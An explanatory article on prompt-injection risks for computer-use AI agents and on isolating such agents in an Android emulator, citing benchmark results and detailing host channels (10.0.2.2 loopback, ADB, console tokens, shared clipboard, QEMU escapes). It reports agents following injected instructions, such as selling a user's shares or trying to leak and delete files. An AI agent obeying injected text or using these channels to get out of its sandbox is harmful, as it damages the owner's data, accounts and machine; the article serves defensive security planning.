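GPT-4o completed 82% of the harmless tasks and 60% of the risky ones. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, refused 67% of the risky tasks, but it also refused 73% of the harmless ones, so its refusals didn't reflect good judgement.

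Models often recognised a danger when asked about it but not while carrying out a task. GPT-4o detected the problem in 92% of cases when it was given only the risky content and a question about it, but handled only 36% of the risks properly when acting as an agent. Telling it to write down safety concerns before each action raised its refusal rate on risky tasks from 6% to 36% and had little effect on harmless tasks.

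Another 50 tasks tested prompt injection. In one, the agent was asked to read a text message that contained an instruction to sell the user's shares, and it sold them. GPT-4o defended against three of the 50 attacks, Gemini 1.5 Pro against eight and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 15. The sale of the shares is account damage, and using an emulator instead of a real phone would not prevent it.

OS-Harm, a desktop test from 2025, covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour in an environment like OSWorld's. A language model judges the runs. Liao and colleagues object that an injection could mislead the judge as well as the agent. They used scripts instead to check whether their own attacks had succeeded.

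### Injection on a desktop

For RedTeamCUA, Liao and colleagues connected an OSWorld virtual machine to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. They combined nine ordinary requests with 24 attacks, using two versions of each request and two forms of each attack, for a total of 864 tests. Some attacks tried to steal files, some to delete or alter data, and some to make the computer unusable. The attacker could write only where an ordinary user could post.

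In the main experiment, each agent started with the malicious text already in front of it and tried each task three times. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of the tests against GPT-4o and 42.9% of those against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI's Operator did much better, mostly because it asks the user before risky steps. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of tests if the user stopped every suspicious step, and in 30.9% if the user approved everything. The rate for a real user would presumably fall between the two.

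Stealing files was harder for the agents than deleting them because it takes more steps. No agent leaked a file through the forum or the file-sharing service. But the GPT-4o and Claude agents tried to in at least 43% of those tests, so here too the agents' lack of skill protected the owner.

A second experiment used 50 of the tests in which attacks had succeeded most often. The agents now started from the beginning of the task and had to find the malicious page themselves.

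| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Operator, with a careful user | 10% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the agent became more dangerous as it became more capable. Opus 4 failed to reach the malicious page in 11 of the 50 tests and failed to complete the attack in six. Opus 4.5 failed in either of these ways in only three of the 46 tests it finished. Opus 4.6 was the first to recognise the attack often enough to offset its greater skill. It did so in 25 tests, compared with three for Opus 4.5, and the other 25 attacks succeeded.

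### Injection rates for 2026 models

Developers now publish prompt-injection success rates in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks released with it. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives separate figures for an agent that works through a graphical interface. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another.

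Rates fell considerably by July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |

In a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the benchmark also covers agents that don't operate a screen.

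Anthropic reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers can also invent methods that the test didn't include. A browser agent faces fewer kinds of content than one that also opens local files and other programs, so the result may not apply to a whole desktop.

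### Why a low rate still matters

If each attack succeeds with probability q, and attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At 0.2% per attack, this comes to 2% after ten attacks, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000.

The formula overstates the danger when an attacker keeps trying the same target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, as the formula assumes, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Presumably attacks almost never work in some scenarios and succeed early in others. The formula is probably a better guide for an owner whose agent visits many different pages, since each page is a new scenario.

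Suppose her agent does 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, and meets a malicious instruction in one task out of 100. It would meet 73 attacks in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 14% if each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, and about 77% if each has a 2% chance. The rate of one task in 100 is an assumption, and the true rate depends on which sites the agent visits.

Even a 0.2% success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker. A single comment on a popular page might reach 100,000 agents, and at that rate about 200 of them would follow its instructions.

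Mistakes add up in the same way, even without an attacker. An agent that destroys something valuable in one task out of 10,000 has about a 52% chance of doing so at least once in 7,300 tasks. Ordinary benchmarks would almost certainly miss this fault, because they have only a few hundred tasks and most of their scripts check only whether the agent did what it was asked.

### What the usual defences change

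Training can teach a model to treat text on a screen as information rather than as an order. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in RedTeamCUA suggests that this can work, and the July figures suggest further progress. But training only makes a model less likely to obey malicious text and can't guarantee that it never will. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

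A classifier is a separate program that looks for attacks and blocks them. Google offers one that scans screenshots for hidden instructions, but it is off unless the developer turns it on. Liao and colleagues tried two other detectors, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, on their 50 difficult tests, and the best version caught only 30% of the injections. When a classifier misses an attack, the agent still has all its access.

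Classifiers that look for injected instructions also can't catch the agent's own mistakes, because those involve no hostile text. A guardrail that checks actions can catch some of these mistakes, but the OSGuard results show that it may catch very few.

The evidence for confirmation prompts is stronger. In the 50 difficult tests, they cut successful attacks on Operator from 42% to 10%, assuming the user stopped every suspicious step. A user who has already approved 40 harmless steps may well miss a suspicious one. A prompt also helps only if it appears before the damage and makes clear what is at stake. A user who sees "Replace this file?" may not realize that the file is her only copy of last year's tax return.

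Developers can also turn off some confirmation prompts. One of Google's policies requires confirmation for changes to files, including deletion. The documentation shows how to disable that policy, using the example of an agent that archives old logs in a local folder. An agent doing this task might remove the wrong files. Google warns that the model may still ask for confirmation in some cases, and tells developers to handle such requests whatever their settings.

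All three defences lower the chance of harm without limiting its size. If p is the probability of a damaging action and L is the loss when it happens, then

expected loss = p × L.

Suppose the worst the agent can do is delete photographs that the owner values at $10,000 and hasn't backed up. Reducing p, the yearly chance of this happening, from 2% to 0.2% lowers her expected yearly loss from $200 to $20. But if it happens, she still loses $10,000 worth of photographs. A backup reduces L, the size of the loss, for deleted files but not for stolen ones, because the thief still has a copy. To reduce L for both, she has to keep the files and passwords where the agent can't reach them.

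## What does an emulator keep away from the real machine?

An Android emulator gives the agent a complete phone with its own files, apps and settings. The files on the laptop running the emulator aren't on that phone, so an agent that deletes everything on the phone doesn't affect them, and the owner can restore the phone to its earlier state. This protection depends on the harness sending every action to the emulated phone. It doesn't cover orders, messages or anything else the agent sends over the internet.

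### How the imitation phone works

The emulator is an ordinary program on the laptop. It runs under the owner's account, like her browser, and gets its memory, files and network access from the laptop's kernel. According to Google's *Start the emulator from the command line*, the emulator uses QEMU, a free program that imitates whole computers.

If the emulated phone's system and the laptop are built for the same type of chip, the phone's code can run directly on the laptop's processor. A hypervisor, the component that manages virtual machines, controls this using features built into the chip. Without a hypervisor, the emulator has to translate the code block by block, which Google's *Configure hardware acceleration for the Android Emulator* warns can be quite slow.

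When the guest's code runs directly on the chip instead of being translated, the chip still limits what it can do. aospbooks' *Emulator Architecture*, a chapter of an unofficial book on Android's source code, explains that most instructions run at nearly full speed. When the guest attempts a privileged operation, such as using a device, the processor stops it and passes control to the emulator.

Memory has a similar restriction. Each app uses its own addresses, which go through two conversions:

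app address → address in the phone's memory → address in the laptop's memory.

The guest's kernel controls only the first address conversion. The hypervisor controls the second, which leads only to memory the laptop has set aside for the emulator. Unless the hypervisor has a flaw, no address the emulated phone can use leads to the memory of the laptop's browser.

The guest runs a real Linux kernel, and the Android software above it is the same as on a physical phone or very close to it. This software is written to work with a touchscreen, a modem, a GPS receiver and many other parts, so the emulator imitates them, including 19 sensors. When the owner rotates the virtual phone on her screen, the emulator sends the guest a line of text such as "acceleration:0.0:9.8:0.0", and Android passes it to apps as a reading from the phone's motion sensor.

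Some of the emulator's imitation parts connect to real ones. The emulator can pass graphics work to the laptop's graphics chip, and a developer can connect the emulated phone's camera to the laptop's webcam. These connections are useful, but each one is also a channel between guest and host.

The virtual phone's storage is a few files on the laptop. A read-only file holds the original Android system, and all virtual phones of the same type share it. A second file, userdata-qemu.img, holds this phone's apps, settings and data. A third can imitate a memory card. When the agent deletes a photograph, the gallery app sends the request to the virtual phone's kernel, which writes to the imitation storage chip. The emulator turns this into a change inside userdata-qemu.img. The laptop's kernel receives only the emulator's request to write to that file.

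Android also separates apps from one another by giving each its own user ID and process, and the guest's kernel blocks them from reading one another's private data. Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* says that on a properly configured device, breaking out of this sandbox generally requires compromising the Linux kernel. A security system called SELinux adds rules that support the separation, and the emulator enforces them unless someone turns them off at startup.

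### Deleted files, a malicious app and changed settings

If the agent tries to delete every file it can see, which ones it can delete directly depends on where they are stored. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that users control shared storage, apps control their own private folders, and Android controls special system locations. The agent can open a file manager and delete the photographs and downloads in shared storage. It normally can't open the shop app's private folder from the file manager, but it can erase the same data by clearing the app's storage in Settings.

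All of this damage stays inside the phone's data file and the memory card file. The original system file is read-only, and the laptop's documents aren't in any folder the agent can open.

Suppose a web page leads the agent to install a malicious app. Android allows apps from any source if the user consents, but the agent taps the consent button in the user's place. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a general rule that the user, the app's developer and the platform must all agree to an action. The rule protects the user only when the taps reflect what the user wants.

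Once installed, the app can't read the shop app's private data by default. It can still imitate the shop's login page to collect a password, or ask for permissions that the agent may grant. If it also exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it can take over the whole emulated phone. To reach the laptop, it still needs a way out, such as a flaw in the emulator or the hypervisor. An escape through the emulator would be serious because the emulator runs under the owner's account and can generally open whatever she can.

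Finally, suppose the agent changes the phone's settings by turning off Wi-Fi, switching the language to Finnish and setting a screen lock with an unrecorded PIN. The phone's Wi-Fi adapter is virtual, so the laptop stays online. The emulator copies the laptop's time zone when it starts, but changing the phone's time zone doesn't affect the laptop. The emulator stores the new settings in the phone's data file, along with the apps.

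A changed setting can still cause trouble later. If the agent allows a browser to install apps, the next errand starts on a less secure phone. The owner may not notice, so resetting the phone before every errand is safer than waiting for a sign of damage.

### Going back to a snapshot

A snapshot preserves the entire state of the phone, including its settings, open apps and user data. The owner could install the shop app, save a snapshot, and then let the agent run. Loading that snapshot afterwards replaces the phone's current contents with the saved ones, which restores the deleted photographs and removes the malicious app and the unknown PIN.

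The emulator doesn't do this by default. Google's *Snapshots* explains that it saves the current state on closing and loads it again at the next start, which makes starting faster. The saved state includes any damage. The owner therefore has to choose the right kind of reset:

| What the owner does | Apps, settings and user data | Memory card file |
|---|---|---|
| Closes and reopens the emulator normally | Damage remains | Damage remains |
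| Loads a snapshot from before the errand | Return to the saved state | Returns to the saved state |
| Starts the emulator with its "wipe data" option | Return to the factory state | Damage remains |

The last row matters if the agent downloaded something harmful onto the memory card. Wiping the phone doesn't change the file that stores the card's contents, so the owner has to delete and recreate that file separately.

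The emulator can also start in a mode that doesn't save a snapshot on closing. Google says this loses all changes, but it also says in the same documentation that app data survives restarts in the emulated phone's data file. Loading a named snapshot is a clearer way to undo an errand's changes to the emulated phone, and the owner can check that it worked.

Any update to the emulator or the Android system image invalidates existing snapshots, as does a change to the virtual phone's settings. An owner who installs a security update therefore has to build a new clean starting point. This is a nuisance, but putting off updates to keep a snapshot would be worse, since those updates can fix the flaws that let code escape the emulator.

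A reset also can't undo changes already made outside the phone or recall information already sent from it. The shop still has the order, a friend still has the email, and whoever collected a password still has it. If the agent deleted photographs from an online drive, the restored phone may show them briefly, then remove them again when it syncs.

The timing of the snapshot matters too, because one saved after the malicious app arrived will restore that app. If the owner saves a snapshot while signed in to the shop, every errand starts with access to her account, and the snapshot on her laptop contains that login. Saving it before signing in is safer, but she then has to log in for each errand.

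Resetting the phone also erases any useful work the agent did there and evidence of what happened. Google recommends keeping detailed logs of prompts, screenshots and actions. The harness can store these outside the emulator, where a reset won't erase them.

### The case in four premises

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case for running an agent in an emulator has four premises:

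1. Every action the model requests takes effect in the guest.
2. The guest can reach the host only through known channels.
3. Those channels are closed or harmless.
4. The guest holds nothing valuable and can do no harm over the network.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, the agent can't damage the laptop's files or programs. If premise 4 is also true, a reset can repair even the worst possible loss.

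This argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Prasakis takes the same approach with his own sandbox, assuming that the agent is hostile and has full control inside it, for whatever reason. An agent that misreads a button faces the same barrier as one that follows a stranger's instructions. This is the main advantage of an emulator over training, classifiers and confirmation prompts, which only make a harmful action less likely.

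Prasakis also distinguishes two boundaries. The "south" boundary, between the sandbox and the host, protects the host. The "north" boundary, between the sandbox and all other machines, protects data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other. Premises 1 to 3 concern the south boundary, and premise 4 concerns the north.

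Damage to the laptop requires at least one of the first three premises to fail, so its probability has an upper limit:

P(host damage) ≤ P(1 fails) + P(2 fails) + P(3 fails).

The risk is at most the sum of the chances of each failure, even if the failures are related. Suppose that over a year there is a 5% chance that the harness carries out some action on the laptop, a 0.1% chance that hostile code finds an unknown way out of the emulator, and a 1% chance that the owner leaves a harmful channel open. These invented numbers add up to a limit of 6.1%. A flawless emulator would lower the limit only to 6%, while a corrected harness would lower it to 1.1%. The actual risk is smaller than the limit, because the agent also has to do something harmful through one of these gaps.

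The list of channels in premise 2 has to include indirect ones. If the phone and laptop both sync with the same online drive, a file deleted on the phone may disappear from the laptop too. The deletion reaches the laptop through the internet, even though the emulator is working perfectly.

Premise 4 is the hardest to combine with useful work. Cua's *How sandboxes work*, documentation from a company that provides sandboxes for agents, claims that actions inside a sandbox affect only that sandbox. This is reasonable for files and programs, but it isn't true of an agent signed in to a shop. The grocery errand needs an account and eventually a payment, so premise 4 is false from the start. The emulator can still protect the laptop, but the owner needs other ways to limit what the agent can do with the account.

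### Does every action take effect in the guest?

Premise 1 is a fact about the harness, and a developer can check it by reading the code. In Schmid's script, the actions that the model is meant to use work like this:

| Action | What the script does | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tap, type, swipe or press a key | Runs Android's input command through ADB | Guest |
| Open an app | Starts it with an Android testing tool | Guest |
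| List the apps | Queries Android's package manager | Guest |
| Capture the screen | Has Android take the picture, then receives it through ADB | Guest, with a copy sent to the host |
| Wait | Pauses the script | Host, harmlessly |

The script satisfies premise 1 if the model uses only these actions, but a developer should add the missing check against the permitted list before relying on the script.

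Typing text can also run commands, because the script passes the text to Android's command shell, which treats some punctuation as instructions. A search for "salt & vinegar" would type only "salt", because the shell reads the ampersand as the end of a command. The text "milk;reboot" would type "milk" and then probably restart the phone. This gives the model a crude command line inside the guest, with wider powers than an ordinary app has. Premise 1 is still true, since the commands run on the emulated phone, but the short list of permitted actions restricts the agent less than it seems to.

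Premise 1 fails if any tool gives the model a command line or file access on the laptop. The command-line tool in Anthropic's opening example would do so if it ran on the laptop. Anthropic tells developers to perform mouse and keyboard actions "on your container or virtual machine", but the developer's code determines where each tool runs. That code could send clicks to the emulator while running the model's typed commands on the laptop.

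Even permission to read the laptop's files breaks the emulator's isolation. Suppose the developer adds a tool that copies any file from the laptop to the emulated phone, so that the agent can attach documents to emails. A malicious instruction could make the agent copy a tax return and send it to a stranger. The owner would still have the original but could no longer control who sees its contents.

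An agent can also operate the emulator from outside. Devin's documentation describes a coding agent that controls an Android emulator through ADB commands and by using the emulator's window on the agent's own desktop. The agent can reach that whole desktop, so the desktop's isolation matters more than the emulator's. If someone copied this arrangement on a personal laptop, the emulator would provide almost no protection, because the agent could click outside the emulator's window and onto the real desktop.

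Commands could also reach the owner's real phone if it is plugged in with debugging enabled. ADB treats an emulator like a physical device, and Schmid's script doesn't name a device unless the developer provides one. According to Google, a command without a named device goes to the first one in the list, though ADB may instead refuse an ambiguous command. It is safer for the harness to give the emulator's identifier with every command.

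The owner could also prepare for mistakes in the harness by running it and the emulator under a separate account on the laptop, with no permission to open her documents. A tool that wrongly acted on the laptop would then have much less to damage. This reduces the harm if premise 1 is false, but it doesn't make the premise true.

A stronger option is to put the harness and emulator together in a virtual machine. Freestyle's *How to Run Android in a Sandbox* describes running a hardware-accelerated emulator this way on a cloud service, so Google's statement that such an emulator can't run inside another virtual machine is too broad. The outer machine does have to support virtualization inside a guest. Resets also become more complicated, because restoring a snapshot of the outer machine taken while the emulator was running can leave ADB unable to connect, according to Freestyle, which advises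 stopping the emulator first.

### Five places to run an agent

The same errand could run in other environments. This table assumes that the harness sends every action to the one named and that the owner hasn't shared any folders with it:

| Where the agent runs | The laptop's files | Other apps' data in that environment | The home network | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Protected, but the host's kernel is shared | Usually little protection | Usually exposed | Delete and recreate |
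| Desktop virtual machine | Protected by a separate kernel | Usually little protection | Usually exposed | Load a snapshot |
| Emulated phone | Protected by a separate kernel | Protected from malicious apps by default | Usually exposed | Load a snapshot |
| Rented cloud device | Protected by separate hardware | Depends on the system | Protected | Delete and recreate |
| Spare physical phone | Protected by separate hardware | Protected from malicious apps by default | Exposed if on the same network | Factory reset |

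None of these five protects an online account that the agent has permission to use. If the agent orders 200 eggs, the shop receives the same order whichever one is used.

The container's main advantage is convenience. According to Cua, containers start faster than full virtual machines because they don't boot their own kernel. On the owner's laptop, a separate kernel is probably worth a few extra minutes at startup, especially if the agent may install unfamiliar software. On a Mac, the usual container tools already add a virtual machine, so the difference is smaller.

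Google also counts a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions as a possible secure environment. A profile can keep the agent away from the owner's usual logins, but the browser still runs on her laptop. A profile like this may be adequate for looking up prices on a few known websites, but it's a poor substitute for any environment in the table if the agent might download and open files.

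Renting a device moves the agent to another company's hardware. Cua offers an Android virtual machine that a developer controls with the same touch commands as a local emulator. Even a complete escape from that machine wouldn't put the attacker on the owner's laptop. But the company's computers hold her shop login and anything else she puts on the phone. The harness may also still run on her laptop, so renting the device isn't enough to establish premise 1.

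A spare phone avoids this dependence on a provider and has no emulator for hostile code to escape from. It is harder to restore, since a factory reset removes everything and someone has to install the apps again. With a SIM card, it can also call an expensive number or send text messages, which an emulated phone can't do because its modem is simulated and has no connection to a phone network. The emulator's GPS position is simulated too, although the internet connection may still reveal roughly where the owner is.

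### A phone emulator or a desktop virtual machine?

A phone emulator and a desktop virtual machine give the laptop similar protection, since each gives the guest its own kernel. Cua, for example, uses QEMU for its Android sandboxes and some of its Windows ones. The settings and the quality of the software matter more than whether the guest displays a phone or a desktop.

Inside the guest, a phone system restricts apps and the agent more than an ordinary desktop does. If the agent installs a malicious program on a desktop, that program can often read all the user's documents. Android keeps an app out of other apps' private data unless the app finds a flaw or another way in. Android's system image is also read-only, and a standard phone usually has no command line for the agent to open from a menu.

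Android keeps apps apart from each other, but this restricts the apps more than it restricts the agent. The agent uses the screen as the owner would, so it can open her mail, read a message and type it into another app without any app breaking a rule. An owner who fills the emulated phone with her accounts and photographs therefore loses most of the benefit of keeping apps apart.

Google made the Android emulator for testing apps, which also weakens its isolation slightly, because testing calls for cameras, graphics and remote control. Each of those features adds software that an attacker might exploit or a connection that the owner might leave open. A desktop virtual machine can have the same weakness if the owner turns on shared folders and a shared clipboard, so neither choice is clearly safer for the laptop until the settings have been checked.

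The main reason to choose a phone emulator is therefore that the errand suits a phone. The shop may have a better app than website, or a small model may be more reliable with large buttons. If the errand needs a spreadsheet program, a well-configured desktop virtual machine can protect the laptop about as well as an emulator can. An empty virtual machine with no shared folders is safer than an emulated phone that holds the owner's bank app, email and family photographs.

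## How can the separation between emulator and computer fail?

Most routes from an emulated phone to the laptop are features Google added deliberately. The owner can find them in the documentation and close most of them. A flaw in the isolation software is harder to deal with because she can't close it if nobody has found it. The safety case assumes that the known channels are closed or harmless, which an open feature could make untrue. It also assumes that there are no other channels, and an unknown flaw could be one.

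### An address that leads back to the laptop

Programs on the same computer often communicate over the loopback interface, a network connection that never leaves the machine and has the address 127.0.0.1. For example, a photo organiser might show its library there as a web page. Such programs often don't ask for a password, because only software on the same computer is supposed to be able to connect.

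The emulated phone can also connect to the laptop. Inside the phone, 127.0.0.1 refers to the phone itself, but Google reserves 10.0.2.2 as an alias for the laptop's loopback interface. Developers use it to test an app against a server on their own machine. The route is open by default, and Google lists "Internet and host access" as a feature of the emulator's Ethernet connection.

Suppose the photo organiser uses port 8080 and its page has a "Delete album" button. If the agent opens 10.0.2.2:8080 in the phone's browser, it gets the same page as the owner and can press that button. Doing so would delete the photographs from the real laptop, even with the emulator working as designed.

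The virtual router between the emulated phone and the laptop does little to restrict the phone's outgoing connections. It can pass any connection that uses TCP or UDP, the protocols that carry most internet traffic, and has no built-in limit on port numbers. The phone can also use the laptop's network, which may give it access to a printer or the home router's settings page.

The easiest remedy is to close programs that the owner doesn't need during the errand and set passwords on the rest. For more protection, a firewall rule can block the emulator's connections to the loopback interface and the home network, because the emulator runs as an ordinary program on the laptop.

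She should test the rule, because many firewalls ignore loopback traffic by default. She can start a small web server on the laptop and try to open its page at 10.0.2.2 from the emulated phone. A ping is no use as a test, because the emulator may not support it even when web connections work. The rule also has to leave the harness's ADB connection working.

The emulator can send all its TCP connections through a proxy, a program that could allow the shop's website and block everything else. UDP traffic would still need a firewall rule.

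Running the emulator and harness together in a virtual machine separates them from the laptop more thoroughly, because 10.0.2.2 then leads to the virtual machine's loopback interface, where the photo organiser isn't running. The virtual machine may have its own route to the laptop, so the owner should run the same test from inside the virtual machine.

Inside the phone, Android 17 blocks apps built for that version from the local network by default, according to Google's *Local network permission*. This can't replace the firewall rule, because apps built for older versions are exempt, an agent can tap "Allow" when an app asks for permission, and the block may not cover 10.0.2.2.

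### Emulators that share a network

Until recently, each emulated phone was behind its own virtual router, and two phones on one computer could communicate only after someone had set up a connection between them. *Test Multi-Device Interactions with the Android Emulator* (Jenkins, 2026) announced that emulator version 36.5 links all the emulators running on the same computer through a shared virtual Wi-Fi network, which is on by default. Google's *Interconnecting Emulator instances* explains that one phone can now discover another and connect directly to its address. The stable version had reached 37.1 by August 2026, according to Google's *Android Emulator 37 Closed Issues*, so an up-to-date emulator has this feature.

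Suppose the owner uses one emulated phone for the agent's shopping and another for her bank app. If the agent installs a malicious app on the shopping phone, that app can send traffic directly to the bank phone, though it can get in only if something there accepts the connection. Restoring the shopping phone from a snapshot wouldn't undo any damage to the bank phone.

Running one emulator at a time avoids the problem. If she needs two, she can put them in separate virtual machines. Jenkins notes that developers can also disable the shared network, although the right setting may depend on the version. Google's *Allow to disable Wi-Fi p2p features* added the option "--disable-wifi-p2p" to the emulator's network simulator for debugging. Google's *Advanced emulator networking features* explains how to pass options to the simulator but doesn't list this option.

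Google's *Wi-Fi*, last updated in 2023, describes a start-up setting that turns off the emulated Wi-Fi. This should remove the phone from the shared network, but the phone would keep its Ethernet connection and could still use 10.0.2.2.

### Clipboard, folders and control ports

Google's emulator has several other connections to the laptop:

| Channel | Default | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| ADB | On | Unplug real phones and block the guest's route to the laptop |
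| Control console | On, protected by a token | Keep the token file private and never empty it |
| gRPC control service | Off when introduced in 2019 | Leave it off or require a token |
| Clipboard | On in Android Studio's built-in emulator since 2020 | Turn off clipboard sharing |
| Laptop folders | Not shared | Copy only the files an errand needs |
| Microphone | Off since 2019 | Leave it off |
| Webcam | Depends on the virtual phone's settings | Set the camera to "none" |

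The harness needs ADB, so the owner can't simply turn it off. The ADB server, a program on the laptop, passes commands to all connected devices. *Android on PC* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a security study of six consumer emulators, found that an app inside an emulated phone could connect back to this server on the host. The same may be possible in Google's emulator, because the address 10.0.2.2 leads to the interface where the server normally listens. A malicious app on the emulated phone might then send commands to a real phone plugged into the laptop.

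The control console is a text connection for managing the emulated phone. Its commands can be used to fake an incoming text message, forward network ports, or load and delete snapshots. Google's *Send emulator console commands* explains that the console accepts connections only from the laptop. This may not keep the emulated phone out, since a connection through 10.0.2.2 also arrives on the laptop's loopback interface.

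The console's stronger protection is its token, a random password stored in a file in the owner's home folder. Google's code lets only the owner's account read the file, and the emulated phone has no access to that folder. But emptying the file turns off the password check, and an agent could get the token if its harness has a tool for reading files on the laptop. An agent with the token could delete the clean snapshot the owner planned to restore.

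Google (2019) added another control service, built on gRPC, a framework for remote commands. It was off by default, and Google warned developers not to make it available to other machines unless they understood the security implications. Using the service now requires a token if Android Studio, Google's program for app developers, started the emulator. A February 2024 update, listed in Google's *Emulator release notes*, also let test programs inside the phone use the service. Schmid's script doesn't need it.

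A shared clipboard can leak data even if the agent has no technical skill. Google's *Emulator 30.0.19 Canary* (2020) turned on clipboard sharing for the emulator built into Android Studio. If the owner copies a password on her laptop, the agent may be able to paste it into a web form on the phone. The agent can also copy a command on the phone, which she might paste into her laptop's terminal without reading it. Genymotion, another Android emulator for developers, avoids this risk by leaving clipboard sharing off by default, according to Genymotion's *Clipboard*.

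Google lists no start-up option for sharing a laptop folder with the emulator. Files move between the two when someone sends them through the emulator's window or ADB. However, one advanced option passes settings directly to QEMU, the software the emulator is built on, so a customised set-up could share more than the standard one.

Until January 2019, the emulator let the emulated phone use the laptop's microphone by default. A Reddit user reported that the emulator responded to "OK Google", the spoken phrase that starts Google's assistant. The emulated phone had received sound from the room without its owner's knowledge, even though nobody had attacked it. Google's *Emulator 28.1.4 Canary* (2019) then turned this input off by default.

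### What QEMU promises, and what Google promises

Even if the owner closes every unnecessary channel, the software that runs the emulated phone may contain flaws. In an escape, code from the guest takes control of QEMU, for example through a bug in an emulated device. The code can then do anything on the laptop that the QEMU process is allowed to do.

QEMU's *Security* lists two conditions for relying on the software to contain a hostile guest. Users must run it with a hardware accelerator, such as KVM on Linux or HVF on a Mac, and choose a machine type from a short list. A machine type is the basic design of the imitation computer, such as "q35" for PC processors or "virt" for ARM processors. If both conditions are met, the developers treat serious isolation bugs as security problems. Without acceleration, users "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation or any security guarantees".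 The same applies to unlisted machine types, even with acceleration.

According to *docs/system/security* (Maydell, 2025), these limits exist because much of QEMU's older code was written without malicious guests in mind, and the project lacks the resources to check and defend all of it. The developers don't promise to treat flaws in an unlisted machine type as security bugs, though such a machine isn't necessarily easy to escape from.

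The owner can lose acceleration without realising it, because Google's emulator by default uses acceleration if it is available and starts without it otherwise. If the virtual phone uses an x86 system image, built for Intel and AMD processors, she can set acceleration to "on" so that the emulator will not start without it. A separate command checks whether the laptop has a suitable hypervisor.

The requirement for a listed machine type is harder to meet. Google maintains its own modified copy of QEMU, and the emulator has virtual hardware that an ordinary QEMU machine lacks. The QEMU project's promise doesn't cover code that Google added, so even with acceleration on, the owner can't use QEMU's policy as evidence that the emulator will contain a hostile guest.

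Google makes no comparable promise in its instructions for starting, controlling or networking the emulator. The closest statement is in *Bugs with negligible security impact*, part of the rules of its programme for reporting Android flaws. Google rejects flaws that occur only on emulators or on rooted phones, where the user has full control of the system, because these devices "do not have the same security boundaries as regular devices".

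That rule covers flaws in Android, not escapes to the laptop, so the owner can't tell from it how Google would handle an escape. But it does mean that the separation between apps may be weaker on an emulated phone than on a physical one. Google's emulator still runs a separate kernel and uses the processor's memory protection. The lack of a promise about escapes leaves a gap in the evidence for the safety case, but it doesn't show that escape is easy.

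The owner can limit what an escape would expose. The QEMU project recommends that, as far as possible, the emulator process have access only to what the guest can already access. An emulator running under the owner's normal account falls far short of this, which is another reason to give it a separate account.

On Linux, SELinux and AppArmor can restrict which files and processes the emulator may use, and namespaces can hide parts of the system from it. QEMU normally leaves these restrictions to the software that launches it, so someone who starts the emulator directly may have to set them up.

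Someone who doesn't need Google's emulator could run Android on a standard QEMU machine that meets both conditions. This would give the owner a clearer security promise but would be somewhat less convenient than Google's version. QEMU accepts all components by default, but it has a setting that rejects any component not explicitly marked as secure.

A guest can also disrupt the laptop without escaping the emulator. The QEMU project advises users to treat QEMU's potential memory use as effectively unlimited, however much memory they give the guest. The owner should therefore set a separate limit on the emulator's memory and save her own work before the agent starts an errand.

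### Six consumer emulators in 2021

*Android on PC* gives evidence of what goes wrong when emulator makers add convenient features. Xu and colleagues tested the Windows versions of BlueStacks, LDPlayer, MEmu, MuMu, NoxPlayer and GameLoop, which people mostly use for mobile games. Each had millions of downloads, according to its maker.

The researchers assumed that the laptop and emulator could be trusted but that the user had installed a malicious app on the emulated phone. The app looked harmless and requested no sensitive permissions. This threat is also realistic for an agent, which might install such an app while following a stranger's instructions.

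To find flaws, the researchers compared each product's Android system with the standard version, traced its connections to Windows, and recorded the traffic when they used a feature. They then sent the same commands from their own app. In most cases, the privileged program that received a command didn't check whether it came from the user or another app.

| What a malicious app could do | Emulators affected |
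|---|---|
| Install an app or replace one during installation | 6 of 6 |
| Connect to ADB without the user's confirmation, if ADB was on | 6 of 6 |
| Read or insert typed text | 5 of 6 |
| Take screenshots of other apps | 3 of 6 |
| Make a fake app appear under a real app's tab | 3 of the 4 with tabs |

In four of the emulators, the user couldn't turn ADB off. In five, ADB gave full control of the emulated phone, so the malicious app could record passwords, change the Android system or install a permanent backdoor.

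BlueStacks tried to protect its commands with a 128-bit token, which is too long to guess. But the token stayed the same until the user reinstalled the product, and any app on the emulated phone could read it. Google's console token is safer in this respect because it is stored in a private file on the laptop.

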